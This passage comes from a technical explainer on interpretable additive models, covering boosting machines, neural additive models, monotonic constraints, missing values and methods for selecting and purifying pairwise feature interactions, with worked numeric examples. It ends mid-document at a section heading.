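3. The errors are now −2.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +3.5. The only possible cut for admissions separates 0 from 2. The average errors on its two sides are −1.5 and +1.5, so the admissions curve becomes −0.75 for no earlier admissions and +0.75 for two.

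The sum of the squared errors falls from 46 to 19 after the age tree and to 12.25 after the admissions tree.

When the second round returns to age, the errors are −1.75, −1.25, +0.25 and +2.75. The best cut is now 65, because patient D has the largest error. The new tree adds −0.46 below 65 and +1.38 above it. The age curve therefore has three levels: −1.96 under 50, +1.04 from 50 to 65, and +2.88 over 65. With enough rounds, such steps can trace almost any shape. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability, and the steps add up on the log-odds scale.

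The low learning rate is meant to share credit fairly between features. Suppose two features are identical. At a rate of 0.5, the first removes half of the error and the second removes half of what is left, so over many rounds the first gets two-thirds of the credit. At 0.04, the current default, the split is about 51 to 49, which is why Nori and colleagues could write that the order of the features does not matter.

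Since February 2024, InterpretML's default has supplemented rotation with a smoothing stage at the start and "greedy" steps, which update the feature expected to give the largest improvement. There are ten greedy steps for every rotating one. The software's reference page, *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, cautions that these changes can improve accuracy but may alter the curves, so two analysts using different versions of the software on the same data can get different graphs. Setting the greedy ratio to zero restores pure rotation.

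The software holds back 15% of the cases and stops when new rounds no longer improve predictions for them. It repeats the whole fit on 16 different samples of the data and averages the 16 curves for each feature. Averaging removes some steps that arose by chance, and the spread of the 16 curves gives an error band.

The trees are not needed after training. The model is then a table for each feature with one height per bin, and a prediction takes one lookup per feature and a sum.

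### Learning the curves with neural networks

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each feature its own subnetwork, which takes the feature's value and returns its contribution to the prediction. The subnetworks are not connected, so age and blood pressure, for example, cannot affect each other's contributions. A plot of a subnetwork's output against its input shows everything the subnetwork does, however many weights it has.

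Training adjusts all the subnetworks together. The computer takes a batch of cases, adds up the subnetworks' outputs for each one, compares the sums with the known outcomes and uses backpropagation to work out how a change in each weight would affect the error. It then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. A design from 1999 had the same additive structure, but an analyst had to inspect plots and add hidden nodes by hand, so its subnetworks usually stayed at one hidden node each.

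Ordinary subnetworks tend to learn smooth curves and miss sharp jumps. Agarwal and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 evenly spaced input values, each with its own random probability of a "yes". A standard network with 1,024 hidden nodes drew a fairly smooth line through these values even after 10,000 passes over the data. They replaced its nodes with exponential units (ExU), which compute

*h*(*x*) = *f*(e^*w* × (*x* − *b*))

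where *w* and *b* are learned and *f* is a function that rises from zero and then levels off at a cap. Because the slope is e^*w*, a small change in *w* makes a big difference: raising *w* from 3 to 4 takes the slope from about 20 to about 55. With *w* at 4 and a cap of 1, the unit goes from fully off to fully on within 0.018 of the feature's scale. The network with exponential units followed the random jumps much more closely.

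That experiment measured only the ability to memorise noise, and the benefit on real data was mixed. Exponential units raised the score for detecting card fraud from about 0.974 to 0.980. On intensive care records, they produced more jagged curves but the same accuracy. For three other datasets, including COMPAS, tuning selected ordinary units.

A subnetwork that can fit any jump can also fit noise, so training includes several restraints. Dropout switches off random hidden nodes during training, which makes the final curve smoother. Weight decay penalises large weights. The output penalty adds the following amount to the error for each case:

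λ₁ × (*f*₁(*x*₁)² + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)²) / *p*

A curve then moves away from zero only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Feature dropout switches off whole subnetworks at random. If two features carry similar information, the model learns to divide their shared effect between them, because either one will sometimes be missing.

Feature dropout makes the curves easier to trust, but settings are usually chosen for predictive performance, which may not favor dropout. When Agarwal and colleagues tuned their models this way, the feature dropout rate was zero on four of five datasets. An analyst who wants credit spread over related features may have to set the rate by hand.

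The last step is ensembling. Networks trained from different random starts and data splits give somewhat different curves, so Agarwal and colleagues averaged 20 networks for their accuracy tests. The average is still an additive model with one curve per feature, so it is no harder to read than a single model.

### Centring and reading a curve

Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from *b*₀ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the height of an uncentred curve means nothing by itself. Suppose a subnetwork for age returns 1, 2, 4 and 5 for the four patients above, an average of 3. The analyst subtracts 3 from the curve and adds 3 to *b*₀, so that zero on the graph marks the average contribution in the training data. The curves in the boosting example needed no centring because each tree's values already averaged zero over the four patients.

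*NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) describes a way to extract the curves of any additive model from its outputs alone. The analyst takes one case, changes a single feature and records how much the output changes on the link scale. The other features' contributions cancel, so the change equals the difference between two heights on that feature's curve. Repeating this for every value of the feature gives the whole curve, which can then be centred.

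In the boosting example, the age curve is +2.88 at age 70, so the model adds 2.88 days to the average stay for a 70-year-old. The curve is 1.83 days higher at 70 than at 60, and that difference is the same however many earlier admissions the patient has. For patient D, the model predicts 6 + 2.88 + 0.75 = 9.63 days, which is closer to the actual 11 days than the first round's prediction of 8.25.

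Agarwal and colleagues interpret a model's FICO score predictions for two credit applicants in the same way. An average account age of 235 months and no use of the available revolving credit, such as credit-card limits, contributed most to one applicant's high score. The other applicant's low score was mainly due to having 57 credit agreements and still owing 68% of the original instalment loans.

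The curve for revolving credit has an unexpected bump, where the predicted score rises slightly until the borrower uses about 10% of the limit, then falls. Agarwal and colleagues trust this bump because most applicants are in that range and every network in the ensemble learned a similar shape. Their graphs draw a faint line for each network and use darker shading where there are more data. Where the lines spread apart and the shading is pale, the curve is mostly guesswork. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because they all learned from largely the same records and would all reproduce an error in them. When features are related, a different set of curves might also predict almost equally well, a problem called concurvity.

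### Smooth or stepped curves

Some real effects are abrupt. In a model of Californian house prices, Agarwal and colleagues found sharp jumps at the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles, which a strongly smoothed spline would blur. Stepped curves capture such jumps but can also add false ones. For example, if a chance cluster of defaults produces a step at 24 months of credit history, two almost identical borrowers on either side of it will get different scores.

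Accuracy is a poor guide to which curve is right, because different fitting methods can produce contradictory curves with equal accuracy, as Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* They judged tree-based models the most trustworthy overall, partly because these models were more faithful to patterns in the data. An analyst who knows that an effect must be gradual still has reason to prefer a smooth curve.

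Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the shapes learned by current methods, both trees and networks, are often too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. His model uses simple hill-shaped functions of two features at a time. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) simplifies the single-feature curve instead. When the outcome is a category, it allows at most one low and one high threshold per numerical feature, so each curve has at most three levels. In data on liver disease, one threshold it found was a bilirubin level of 5.94 mg/dL. Of the patients at or above that level, 58.1% had the most advanced stage, compared with 35.0% of all patients. A doctor can remember such a rule, but it treats levels of 6 and 20 as the same.

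### Missing values

A neural network needs a number for every feature, so analysts often fill gaps with the average, which can leave a false dent in a curve. In the intensive-care model of Agarwal and colleagues, the predicted risk of death dropped suddenly at a value of 332 on a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood. Most patients had never had the measurement, and 332 was the average used in its place. Doctors often skip the test when a patient's breathing seems normal, so the unmeasured patients were at lower risk. The dent helped the model predict risk, but it can't be used to infer the risk for patients whose true value was 332.

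Explainable boosting machines avoid this by giving missing values their own bin. By default, each tree also puts that bin in a separate leaf, which can lead to overfitting if few values are missing. The bin has its own contribution, but InterpretML's *EBM Internals* warns that the software's graphs do not currently display missing values. Anyone reviewing such a model therefore needs to look up that contribution separately.

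In FlagGAM, a missing value triggers no threshold and so adds nothing to the prediction, unless the analyst includes a flag for missingness. When Zhao and Welsch removed values and added noise in three classification datasets, FlagGAM lost less accuracy on average than the other models they tested. On complete data, it was slightly less accurate than the boosting machine.

### Requiring a curve to go one way

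A lender may want a guarantee that a higher income never lowers a credit score. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) defines the requirement for any model as an output that never decreases when one feature increases and everything else stays the same. Checking this in a black box means considering every combination of the other features, whereas in an additive model without interactions the analyst only has to check that one curve never falls. For a boosting machine, this means comparing neighbouring bins. A network's curve has infinitely many points, so the 2022 method penalises falling stretches during training and then verifies in a separate calculation that none remain.

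InterpretML can impose a monotonicity constraint during fitting, but its documentation recommends doing so afterwards. If the age curve must rise but the data show a dip, boosting may recreate the dip through a related feature such as years of employment. The age graph then looks correct, but the model still violates the constraint. The correction after fitting uses isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never changes direction. With equal numbers of cases in each bin, heights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 become 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. This can reduce accuracy because the other curves aren't adjusted to compensate. The correction also leaves any interaction terms unchanged, and one of those could still violate the constraint.

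Constraining each curve separately may not be enough. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) examines credit data with separate counts of payments that were 30 to 59 days late and 60 to 89 days late. Suppose one payment in the shorter category lowers a borrower's score by 20 points and one in the longer category lowers it by 10. Both curves fall as late payments increase, as they should, but a borrower who is already 50 days late could gain 10 points by waiting another two weeks. The paper adds a rule that compares features, so that a longer delay must lower the score at least as much as a shorter one. On its data, the constrained transparent networks were about as accurate as the alternatives.

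Constraints can also remove real patterns. For example, requiring the score to fall whenever revolving credit use rises would flatten the bump below 10% in the FICO model. This would improve the model only if the bump is a quirk of the records rather than a reflection of how borrowers behave, and we can't tell which from the curve alone.

### Many features

A model with eight curves fits on a page, but few people would study one with hundreds. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) works with 369 predictors of how quickly the nerve disease ALS progresses, measured in 1,822 patients. The paper uses two InterpretML commands to shorten a fitted model. One multiplies a curve by a chosen factor, which can be zero, and the other deletes curves that no longer affect the output. However, Chang, Tan and colleagues found that additive models relying on very few features can miss patterns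 and treat rare groups unfairly.

With neural networks, size is also a computing problem. A subnetwork with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 nodes, one of the designs Agarwal and colleagues used, has 6,401 parameters, so 369 features would need about 2.4 million. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) reduces this by training one network that all the features share. The network produces a small set of basis curves *h*₁ to *h*_B, and each feature mixes them with its own weights:

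*f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) = *a*ᵢ₁*h*₁(*x*ᵢ) + … + *a*ᵢ_B *h*_B(*x*ᵢ)

With the same hidden layers and 100 basis curves, the 369 features would need about 47,000 parameters in total. The person reading the model still sees one curve per feature. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) adds a feature-selection step to both kinds of network.

### Trees or networks

For an ordinary table with one outcome to predict, trees are the easier choice. They capture jumps without special units, put missing values in a separate bin and need little tuning. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) tuned a boosting machine that predicts income from census data. Tuning left its AUROC at 0.929 but cut training time from 240 seconds to 26. Neural additive models predict about as well as boosting machines, so accuracy gives little reason to switch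 to them.

Networks are more useful than ordinary trees when the additive model is part of a larger system, because backpropagation can pass through a network to the components before and after it. Agarwal and colleagues used this property with data from more than 3,000 Covid-19 patients. Their additive network took in facts about a patient and produced the parameters of a second model, which estimated how each treatment would change the risk of death. The network's curves showed how a treatment's estimated benefit varied with features such as a marker of inflammation.

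A network can also learn several related outcomes at once and share curves between them. On six artificial tasks built to share most of their structure, this reduced the average squared error by 34%. On the COMPAS data, with men and women as separate tasks, AUROC rose only from 0.737 to 0.739, well within the variation between test runs. But the separate curves showed that the seriousness of the charge mattered almost twice as much for women as for men.

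NODE-GAM is a neural network made of soft decision trees. At the start of training, each tree uses a weighted mixture of all the features. The weights gradually sharpen until one feature has all the weight, and a tree can pass information only to later trees that use the same feature. The fitted curves have the sharp steps of trees, but the network can still learn by backpropagation. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg found that NODE-GAM, the boosting machine and splines performed about equally well on eight medium-sized datasets, with differences often smaller than the variation between test runs. NODE-GAM did better than the boosting machine on larger datasets. When few records had known outcomes, pre-training the network on records without them also improved its performance.

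Liyanage and Thayasivam tried to give boosting machines the same advantage. They trained a neural network on records without outcomes, used it to produce a starting score for each case, and trained the boosting machine to correct that score. AUROC rose from 0.983 to 0.984 for card fraud but fell from 0.887 to 0.881 for heart disease. This version also removes much of the reason for using a boosting machine, because the curves explain only the corrections to a black box's score.

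### Uncertain curves and flexible contributions

Repeated fits give a rough idea of how uncertain a curve is, but they require training many models. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023) gets an error band from a single model. Its method finds the best weights for the subnetworks, then estimates how much those weights could change while still fitting the data reasonably well. Each subnetwork also has a setting that pulls its curve towards zero. The method learns this setting from the data, so curves for useless features flatten out without a separate selection step.

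*Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (2024) simplifies training. According to Koike, it builds each curve from a single layer of random waves, which makes the error function convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. For boosted trees, *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) modifies the boosting algorithm to allow formal statistical inference about the curves.

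*Neural Additive Experts* (2026) loosens the additive model instead. It gives each feature several small networks, called experts, and a gate that weights them based on the other features. Two 70-year-olds can therefore get different contributions for age. The contributions still add up to the prediction, but a reader can no longer read each one off a single curve.

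## Adding interactions between pairs of features

An additive model gives a feature's value the same contribution whatever the other features are, which can be wrong. For example, suppose a city's average bicycle rentals per hour are as follows, and the four combinations are equally common.

| | 8 am | 2 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Working day | 400 | 200 |
| Day off | 100 | 300 |

The average is 250 at both hours, so the best curve for hour is flat. Working days average 300 and days off 200, so a working day adds 50 to the prediction and a day off subtracts 50. The model predicts 300 for both hours of a working day and 200 for both hours of a day off, and all four predictions are wrong by 100. Anyone reading the curves would conclude that the hour makes no difference.

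In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) proposed adding terms for selected pairs of features:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Each pair term is a surface that software can draw as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. In a boosting machine, the term is a table with one number for each combination of bins, so it adds one lookup to each prediction. In the bicycle example, a pair term with the values +100, −100, −100 and +100 corrects all four predictions.

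How much adding pairs helps depends on the data. On hourly bicycle rentals, Chang and colleagues found that pairs cut the typical error from about 100 rentals to about 50 in both NODE-GAM and the boosting machine. On intensive-care records, pairs raised the AUROC by only about 0.014. They made almost no difference in predicting which customers would leave a company.

Whether two features interact also depends on the scale. Lou and colleagues give the example log(*x*₁²*x*₃) + *x*₂*x*₃. The first part equals 2 log(*x*₁) + log(*x*₃), which two separate curves can represent, so only the second part is an interaction. So if effects multiply, as they often do for counts, a logarithmic link may remove the need for a pair term.

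### Ranking the candidates

A dataset with *p* features has *p*(*p* − 1)/2 pairs, or 435 for 30 features and 67,896 for the 369 predictors in the ALS data. Nobody could read so many heat maps, and many of them would show only noise.

The most thorough way to choose pairs is to fit a surface to the model's remaining errors for every pair, add the pair that reduces those errors most, refit the whole model and repeat. This is too slow for large datasets, so Lou and colleagues devised a shortcut called FAST.

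1. Fit the one-feature curves and record the error that remains for each case.
2. For one pair, place a single cut on each feature, which divides the cases into four groups.
3. Use each group's average error as the prediction for that group, and add up the squared errors that are left.
4. Try every combination of cuts and keep the lowest total as the pair's score.
5. Rank the pairs, lowest total first.

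In the bicycle example, the errors after fitting the curves are +100, −100, −100 and +100. One cut between the hours and one between the types of day put each cell in its own group, which reduces the sum of squared errors from 40,000 to 0. A cut on the hour alone would not reduce the sum, because the errors on each side average zero.

FAST is quick because it keeps running totals for each feature. Once it has the total for one of the four groups, it gets the other three by subtraction, so it does not have to go through the data again for every combination of cuts.

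Two cuts can miss a finer pattern, however. On a four-by-four checkerboard of +1 and −1, the best cuts remove only about 11% of the squared error, while a full heat map would remove all of it. Correlated features can also produce false pairs. In the formula above, if *x*₁ is strongly correlated with *x*₃, *x*₁ and *x*₂ may appear to interact. Lou and colleagues expect a false pair to become less important once the true pair is added and the model is refitted. A method that ranks the pairs only once is more likely to keep a false pair on the shortlist in place of a real one.

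### GAMI-Net

Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020) built this kind of model from neural networks in *GAMI-Net*. Each curve, also called a main effect, has its own subnetwork, as in a neural additive model, and each pair term has a subnetwork with two inputs. Training has three stages.

1. The software trains all the one-feature subnetworks together and ranks them by how much their contributions vary. Starting from a constant, it adds them back in that order and measures the error on held-out cases. It keeps the shortest list whose error is within 1% of the lowest.
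2. It freezes those curves, uses FAST to rank pairs on the remaining errors, and trains up to 20 pair subnetworks together. It then shortens the list of pairs in the same way.
3. It briefly retrains all the surviving subnetworks together, because removing terms can bias the others and because the pairs had to fit around frozen curves.

Yang and colleagues describe three constraints that keep the result readable, one of which is sparsity, the pruning in the first two stages. They tested GAMI-Net on 10,000 artificial cases with 100 features, only six of which affected the outcome. It recovered the six curves and the two true pairs. The boosting machine, which did no pruning, kept 100 curves and 20 pairs, and irrelevant features accounted for more than 10% of the variation in its contributions. GAMI-Net's typical error was 1.04, close to the 1.00 that the noise alone would cause, compared with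 1.80 for the boosting machine, but the true formula was smooth, which favours networks. Across 20 real regression datasets, the two methods performed about equally well.

A heredity constraint limits which pairs of features can enter the model, based on which main effects are already in it. Strong heredity requires the main effects of both features, while weak heredity, which GAMI-Net uses, requires at least one. If the first stage keeps five of 30 features, weak heredity leaves 135 of the 435 pairs to examine and strong heredity leaves 10.

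This rule can exclude a real interaction. In the bicycle example, the curve for hour is flat, so strong heredity would exclude the pair, but weak heredity allows it because the type of day has an effect. If the four cells were instead 400, 200, 200 and 400, both curves would be flat and even weak heredity would exclude the pair, although the interaction accounts for all the variation among the cells. Yang and colleagues argue that such cases are uncommon, citing an analysis of many published experiments. When they turned off the rule for one artificial and two real datasets, accuracy hardly changed.

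Marginal clarity means that a pair term should not carry a main effect. For each pair and each surviving parent, training adds this penalty to the error:

λ × | average over cases of *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) × *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ) |

If the pair term tends to be high where the parent's curve is high, the average is positive, which suggests that the pair term has absorbed part of the curve. In data on 45,211 bank clients, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduced the measured overlap from 1.51 to 0.03 and left the AUROC at 0.933. Raising λ to 1 removed most of the remaining overlap but lowered the AUROC to 0.919.

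The penalty compares the pair term only with the curve that the model has already learned. The pair term could still include a main effect of a different shape, or the main effect of a parent feature that the first stage removed.

### Purifying an interaction

A stricter rule requires every row and column of the pair table to average zero, weighted by how common each cell is. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact method, called purification, for putting any model made of steps, such as a boosting machine, into this form after training.

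For example, a model might have only one term, which depends on a pair of features that are each 0 or 1. The term is 4 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations of values are equally likely.

1. The row where the first feature is 0 averages 0, and the row where it is 1 averages 2. Subtracting these averages from the table and moving them to the first feature's curve leaves 0 and 0 in one row and −2 and +2 in the other.
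2. The columns now average −1 and +1. Moving these to the second feature's curve leaves a checkerboard of +1 and −1.
3. The first feature's curve, 0 and 2, averages 1. Moving that to the constant leaves −1 and +1.

| First feature | Second feature | Constant | First curve | Second curve | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
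| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 |

The predictions are the same as before, but their interpretation changes. In the original form, neither feature has any effect of its own, and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. In the purified form, the two curves and the interaction each account for a third of it.

The original form can also suggest differences that do not exist. A term that is 4 when either feature is 1 looks like a different kind of interaction from a term that is 4 only when both are 1. After purification, the two terms have the same curves, and their checkerboards differ only in sign, so the interactions are equally strong. Anyone comparing the importance of interactions across models should therefore purify the interactions first.

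Purification also depends on the data distribution. Suppose each feature in the example is 1 in 10% of cases, independently of the other. The pair term is still 4 when both are 1, but the purified interaction accounts for 82% of the variance instead of a third. A hospital and a clinic with different patients could therefore get different purified graphs from the same model.

When features are dependent, correcting the columns can disturb the rows, so the algorithm alternates between them. Lengerich and colleagues prove that each step at least halves the amount left to move, and in their tests the first step moved nearly all of it.

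An unpurified graph can be very misleading. In one of their examples with real data, a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the heat map of latitude and longitude put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. This was a side effect of high prices around Los Angeles and San Francisco, and it disappeared after purification.

Purification can also make curves rougher. A boosting machine fits its curves before its pair terms, so purification should have little to move from the pairs into the curves. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the curve for age barely changed, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that took part in many interactions, changed noticeably. Lengerich and colleagues point out that the roughness was already in the model, hidden in the pair terms.

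A purified curve shows only a feature's average effect. In the bicycle example, the curve for hour is correctly flat, but moving from 8 am to 2 pm lowers rentals by 200 on a working day and raises them by 200 on a day off. To see how changing one feature affects the prediction for a particular case, a reader has to add the change in that feature's curve to the changes in all the pair terms that include it.

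### Letting a foundation model choose the pairs

FAST scores each pair with a very crude model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabDistill, which uses a much stronger one. This model, TabPFN, is a neural network already trained on large numbers of artificial tables. It takes a new table's training cases as part of its input and predicts further cases without being retrained. To find the interactions behind each prediction, a post-hoc method hides different combinations of features and records how the predictions change, which takes a lot of computation. TabDistill then passes the interactions that turn up most often to an ordinary boosting machine, which makes the final predictions without TabPFN.

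Jia and colleagues compared TabDistill with FAST and with RuleFit, which takes interactions from decision rules, on 79 datasets with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. They ranked nine methods on each dataset, seven of which were versions of TabDistill. With a single interaction, TabDistill's average rank for absolute error on the regression datasets was 1.8, compared with 3.6 for FAST and 6.7 for RuleFit. With eight interactions, the ranks were 4.2, 4.9 and 4.7 respectively. FAST did slightly better than TabDistill on AUROC with five or six interactions. TabDistill is therefore most useful when the model can include only one or two interactions.

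Ranks do not show how large the differences are. In the one case that Jia and colleagues describe in detail, predicting the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars with ten interactions, the average error was 536 with TabDistill and 540 with FAST, a difference of less than 1%. The comparison was also uneven, because FAST can choose only pairs, while five of TabDistill's ten terms combined three or more features. One such term combined longitude, latitude and model type. In the north-east, the median price was the lowest of four regions for sport models and the highest for other models. A single heat map cannot show a term with three features, so an analyst who wants a readable model may prefer to restrict TabDistill to pairs.

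### Simpler surfaces

A heat map can be hard to read even for a well-chosen pair, which is why Koike's BAM uses only simple hills and valleys. Each one has the form

*f*(*z*) = *a* × exp(−½ *d*(*z*)²)

Here *z* is the pair of feature values, *a* is the height (negative for a valley), and *d* is the distance from the centre, measured in units of the hill's width. The hill can be rotated, and its width can differ on each of its four sides, so eight numbers describe the surface: one for the height, two for the centre, one for the angle and four for the widths. BAM has no separate curves for single features. During training, each of a hill's two inputs narrows to a single feature, as in NODE-GAM's trees. If both narrow to the same feature, the hill becomes a curve.

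Koike's model of survival on the Titanic has three terms. The first raises the log-odds of survival for women in first class, the second lowers them for adults in third class, and the third raises them for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the constant is −0.010 and the three terms are +0.005, −2.012 and +0.097. The sum is about −1.92, almost all of it from the second term, which gives the passenger a 13% chance of survival.

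Such a model is easy to check against history, but its terms overlap. A reader who wants the effect of being a woman has to combine the first and third hills, because the model doesn't separate main effects from interactions. The result of training also depends on the random starting point, so Koike trains the model ten times and keeps the version with the lowest training error. He leaves open whether the same data could support a different set of hills.

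### Measuring how additive a network is

All these methods decide in advance what kinds of interaction a model may contain. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, instead trains an ordinary dense network and penalises it for interactions. The penalty takes two cases, *x* and *x̃*, and swaps the value of feature *i* between them to create two more, *x*⁽ⁱ⁾ and *x̃*⁽ⁱ⁾. It then computes

*Q*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁽ⁱ⁾) − *f*(*x̃*⁽ⁱ⁾) + *f*(*x̃*)

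In an additive model, every contribution is added once and subtracted once, so *Q*ᵢ is always zero. Di Cecco also proves that a model is additive if *Q*ᵢ is zero for every feature and every pair of possible cases. In the bicycle example, swapping the hour between a working day at 8 am and a day off at 2 pm gives *Q*ᵢ = 400 − 200 − 100 + 300 = 400. The additive model's predictions give 300 − 300 − 200 + 200 = 0.

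Training minimises the usual squared error plus λ times the average of *Q*ᵢ². On Californian house prices, a λ of 0.1 removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. A λ of 300 removed nearly all of it and raised the error to 0.470. Most of the interaction the network had learned was therefore unnecessary, but its accuracy depended heavily on the small remainder. On a smaller wine dataset, a moderate penalty lowered the error in all ten runs, presumably because the interactions had been fitting noise.

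The results also cast doubt on choosing interactions by their size in an unrestricted network. In the house-price model, the penalty shrank the interactions involving latitude and longitude, initially the largest, more than a thousandfold. The smallest, involving average household occupancy, shrank only sixfold and became the largest. Over 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between features' interaction sizes before and after the penalty averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to +0.81. These results are not direct evidence against FAST, which ranks pairs by how much error they remove rather than by interaction size.

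A penalised network still contains small interactions of every order, which nobody can list, so it is not a white-box estimator. At λ = 1, the networks retained 15% of the original interaction on average across six datasets. Di Cecco can make a network exactly additive by cutting the connections between features and retraining it, but on the house-price data the retrained network was slightly less accurate than a neural additive model trained from scratch. The penalty is more useful for measuring how far a network's one-feature plots can be trusted.

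### How many pairs to keep

By default, InterpretML allows up to five pairs per feature, or as many as 150 heat maps for a dataset with 30 features. Koike's results on a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals with 13 features show what a reader gains from more graphs.

| Model | Graphs to read | Typical error (rentals per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting machine without pairs | 13 curves | 99.8 |
| BAM | 15 hills or valleys | 66.0 |
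| Boosting machine with pairs | 13 curves and up to 65 heat maps | 49.4 |

With 65 pairs, each feature appears in ten of them on average. To trace the effect of a single feature, a reader then has to combine one curve with about ten heat maps, which few people could do reliably. The contributions to one prediction are still easy to list and sort.

Choosing pairs by held-out error can leave more of them than a person can read. GAMI-Net's 1% rule kept eight of 20 pairs in the bank-client data but all 20 in the bicycle data, where each one improved the predictions. Di Cecco warns of a similar problem with λ. When he tuned it for accuracy on the house-price data, the procedure chose about 0.06 and kept much of the interaction that the penalty was meant to remove. An analyst who needs people to review the whole model should therefore set a maximum number of pairs first, then find the most accurate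 model within that limit.

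## Explainable neural networks: weighted combinations and rule-based zones

Two designs called "explainable neural network" let features interact without heat maps. The xNN, which Vaughan and colleagues developed at the American bank Wells Fargo, draws its curves over weighted combinations of features. The XNN, which the company UMNAI has patented, sorts cases into zones by rules and applies a separate formula in each zone. The abbreviations differ only in the capitalization of the first letter, so anyone who reads that a product contains an explainable neural network has to check which design it is.

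### Curves over weighted combinations

The xNN computes

*f*(*x*) = *m* + *c*₁*h*₁(*b*₁·*x*) + … + *c*_K *h*_K(*b*_K·*x*)

*x* is the list of feature values, and each *b* is a list of weights, one per feature. The product *b*·*x* is the weighted sum of the features. Each *h* is a learned curve over one such sum, each *c* scales its curve, and *m* is a constant.

Suppose one combination is monthly income minus monthly debt payments, and its curve for default risk falls steeply up to $1,000 and is flat after that. An extra $100 of payments then raises the risk of a borrower with $500 to spare but not that of one with $5,000 to spare. An additive model cannot represent this interaction between income and payments. If every combination contains only one feature, the xNN is an ordinary additive model.

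The network has three parts.

1. The projection layer has one node for each combination. Every node receives all the features and computes their weighted sum.
2. Each of these nodes passes its sum to its own subnetwork, which learns one curve, as in a neural additive model. Vaughan and colleagues found that two hidden layers of 12 and 6 nodes could be flexible enough.
3. The combination layer is a single node that multiplies each subnetwork's output by its *c* and adds the results.

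Statisticians already knew this form as the additive index model. Vaughan and colleagues cite a 1984 proof that it can approximate any function as closely as desired if it has enough curves, though that may be more curves than anyone can read. They therefore penalise both the first and the last part of the network during training, by adding to the error

λ₁ × (sum of the absolute values of all the *b* weights) + λ₂ × (sum of the absolute values of all the *c* weights)

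This is an L1 penalty. Unlike a squared penalty, whose effect fades as a weight nears zero, it pushes small weights as strongly as large ones, so it can reduce a weight of little use to exactly zero. The first term leaves few features in each combination, and the second switches off subnetworks the model does not need.

### Recovering a product from two squares

Vaughan and colleagues tested the design on artificial data with six features, each drawn at random between −1 and 1. The outcome was

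*y* = 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂² + 0.5*x*₃*x*₄ + 0.3*x*₅² + noise

The sixth feature had no effect. The noise alone produces an average squared error of 0.0025, which no model can beat on new data except by luck. An xNN with 20 subnetworks reached 0.0028 on held-out cases.

The term *x*₃*x*₄ is an interaction, and no single curve over a combination of *x*₃ and *x*₄ can reproduce it. Two curves can, because

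(*x*₃ + *x*₄)² = *x*₃² + 2*x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₄²

(*x*₃ − *x*₄)² = *x*₃² − 2*x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₄²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 4*x*₃*x*₄, so

0.5*x*₃*x*₄ = 0.125(*x*₃ + *x*₄)² − 0.125(*x*₃ − *x*₄)²

The trained network recovered this form. Only five of its 20 subnetworks were active. One learned a straight line for *x*₁, and two learned parabolas for *x*₂ and *x*₅. The other two learned parabolas over combinations of *x*₃ and *x*₄, one with equal weights and one with weights of opposite sign.

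The table works through a hypothetical case with *x*₁ = 0.2, *x*₂ = −0.4, *x*₃ = 0.6, *x*₄ = 0.4 and *x*₅ = 0.5, for a network that has learned the formula exactly.

| Input to the subnetwork | Value | Curve | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.2 | 0.5 × input | +0.100 |
| *x*₂ | −0.4 | 0.5 × input² | +0.080 |
| *x*₅ | 0.5 | 0.3 × input² | +0.075 |
| *x*₃ + *x*₄ | 1.0 | 0.125 × input² | +0.125 |
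| *x*₃ − *x*₄ | 0.2 | −0.125 × input² | −0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.375 |

The last two contributions sum to 0.12, which is half of 0.6 × 0.4. A reader has to interpret them together because neither parabola means much alone. Vaughan and colleagues also plot the effect of each feature with the others held at zero, and in these plots *x*₃ and *x*₄ appear to have no effect. The plots are correct, because a product is zero when either factor is zero, but a reader who saw only these plots would miss the interaction.

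The decomposition is not unique either. For instance, *x*₃*x*₄ also equals ⅛(2*x*₃ + *x*₄)² − ⅛(2*x*₃ − *x*₄)². Two analysts could therefore fit xNNs that make identical predictions but use different combinations.

### Readable models of the wrong process

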